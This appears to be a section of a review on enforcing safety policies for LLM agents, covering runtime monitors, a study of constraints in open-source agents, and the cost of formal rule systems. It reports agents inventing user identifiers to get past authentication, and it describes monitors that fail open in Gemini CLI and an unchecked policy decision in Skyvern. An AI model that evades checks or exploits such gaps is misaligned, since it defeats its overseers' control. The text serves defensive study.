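Long or changing plans are hard to verify. The verified systems in the survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Methods that check a whole workflow in advance need that workflow to be fixed, but most deployed agents decide what to do as they go. Runtime monitors are better suited to such agents, but their guarantees usually cover a single step or a short sequence.

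In one study of customer-service agents, enforcement blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication or found another unsafe route. Agent-C, by contrast, raised task success. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to Agent-C replacing a forbidden call with a permitted one.

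The review rates the certainty of the evidence for seven of its nine main claims as "very low", the bottom grade on a scale from medical research, because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow fields. A repeated search also found ten eligible studies that the first had missed.

### What popular open-source agents enforce

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how existing agents state their rules. They sampled 496 places where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply, from 40 popular open-source systems, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw. AI agents did much of the analysis, and human reviewers checked it in full or by sample.

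The study found 5,017 constraints in this code. The programs checked 70.5 per cent of them in code. Another 7.6 per cent were "capability-bound", meaning the model lacked the access needed to break them. The remaining 21.9 per cent were only requests in a prompt.

These figures are limited evidence about security. Most of the 5,017 constraints aren't permissions, since a constraint could also be a limit on input length or a rule for retrying after an error. The sample also leaves out closed commercial products and companies' internal agents.

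Weng and colleagues then asked which constraints each call should have. One AI agent derived them from a description of the call's purpose, without access to the code, and reviewers checked the results. By this standard, 63 per cent of 2,699 expected constraints weren't fully met. Of the constraints that required a capability limit, 25 per cent had one. About 82 per cent of the calls had code checks both before and after, but 5.3 per cent met all their expected constraints.

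Gemini CLI had an optional check in which a model judged whether a tool call complied with a security policy. If the model returned nothing, gave an unreadable answer or couldn't be reached, the program allowed the call. If a tool had no policy, the model judged the call against an empty one. In Skyvern, a web-browsing agent, the policy engine could refuse a click, but the code that performed the click did not check the engine's decision.

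Most of the 1,697 unmet constraints were harmless in practice. The researchers judged 290 of them technically exploitable, and in 114 of those cases the missing constraint would have stopped or narrowed the attack. These stemmed from 60 underlying faults, 38 of which could be triggered in tests. Deciding what a call ought to check also takes judgement, and other analysts would have drawn up a somewhat different list.

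### Are formal rules worth the cost?

People can read a formal rule and find out why a call failed. NOMOS stores the original policy sentence with each rule and returns that sentence to the agent when the rule blocks a call. People can also tighten rules without losing earlier exclusions, and software can check changes before they take effect. In *ActGov* (2026), a model revises rules after attacks and false alarms, but the system deploys the new set only if a solver finds no way for the set to break certain fixed rules. One fixed rule might forbid any network request that comes from injected text.

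Repairs in code also seem to work. Weng and colleagues wrote patches for all 38 faults they had triggered, and each patch stopped the original attack. In 23 cases, the patch left no other route of attack open. Some of the other 15 faults needed a judgement about meaning, which matching a fixed pattern can't provide.

However, a stricter rule can make an agent much less useful. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, NOMOS replaced a rule that never took effect with a broader one. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent.

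Rules take work to write and maintain, too. NOMOS needs people to prepare a vocabulary of conditions for each field of business before it can compile anything, and Dantas and colleagues doubt that experts can write rules fast enough for all the places where companies want agents. More expert time wouldn't help much with a harm like the rewritten interview feedback, because the agent makes the same tool calls whether the feedback is true or false.

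Formal rules are probably worth the effort when an action is hard to undo and the policy can name exactly what it covers. Sending the payroll file qualifies, since few people should ever receive it and an administrator can list them. Even that short list needs updating. If the company changes accountants, the new one will soon complain that the file hasn't arrived, but nobody is likely to notice that the assistant is still allowed to send it to the old one.
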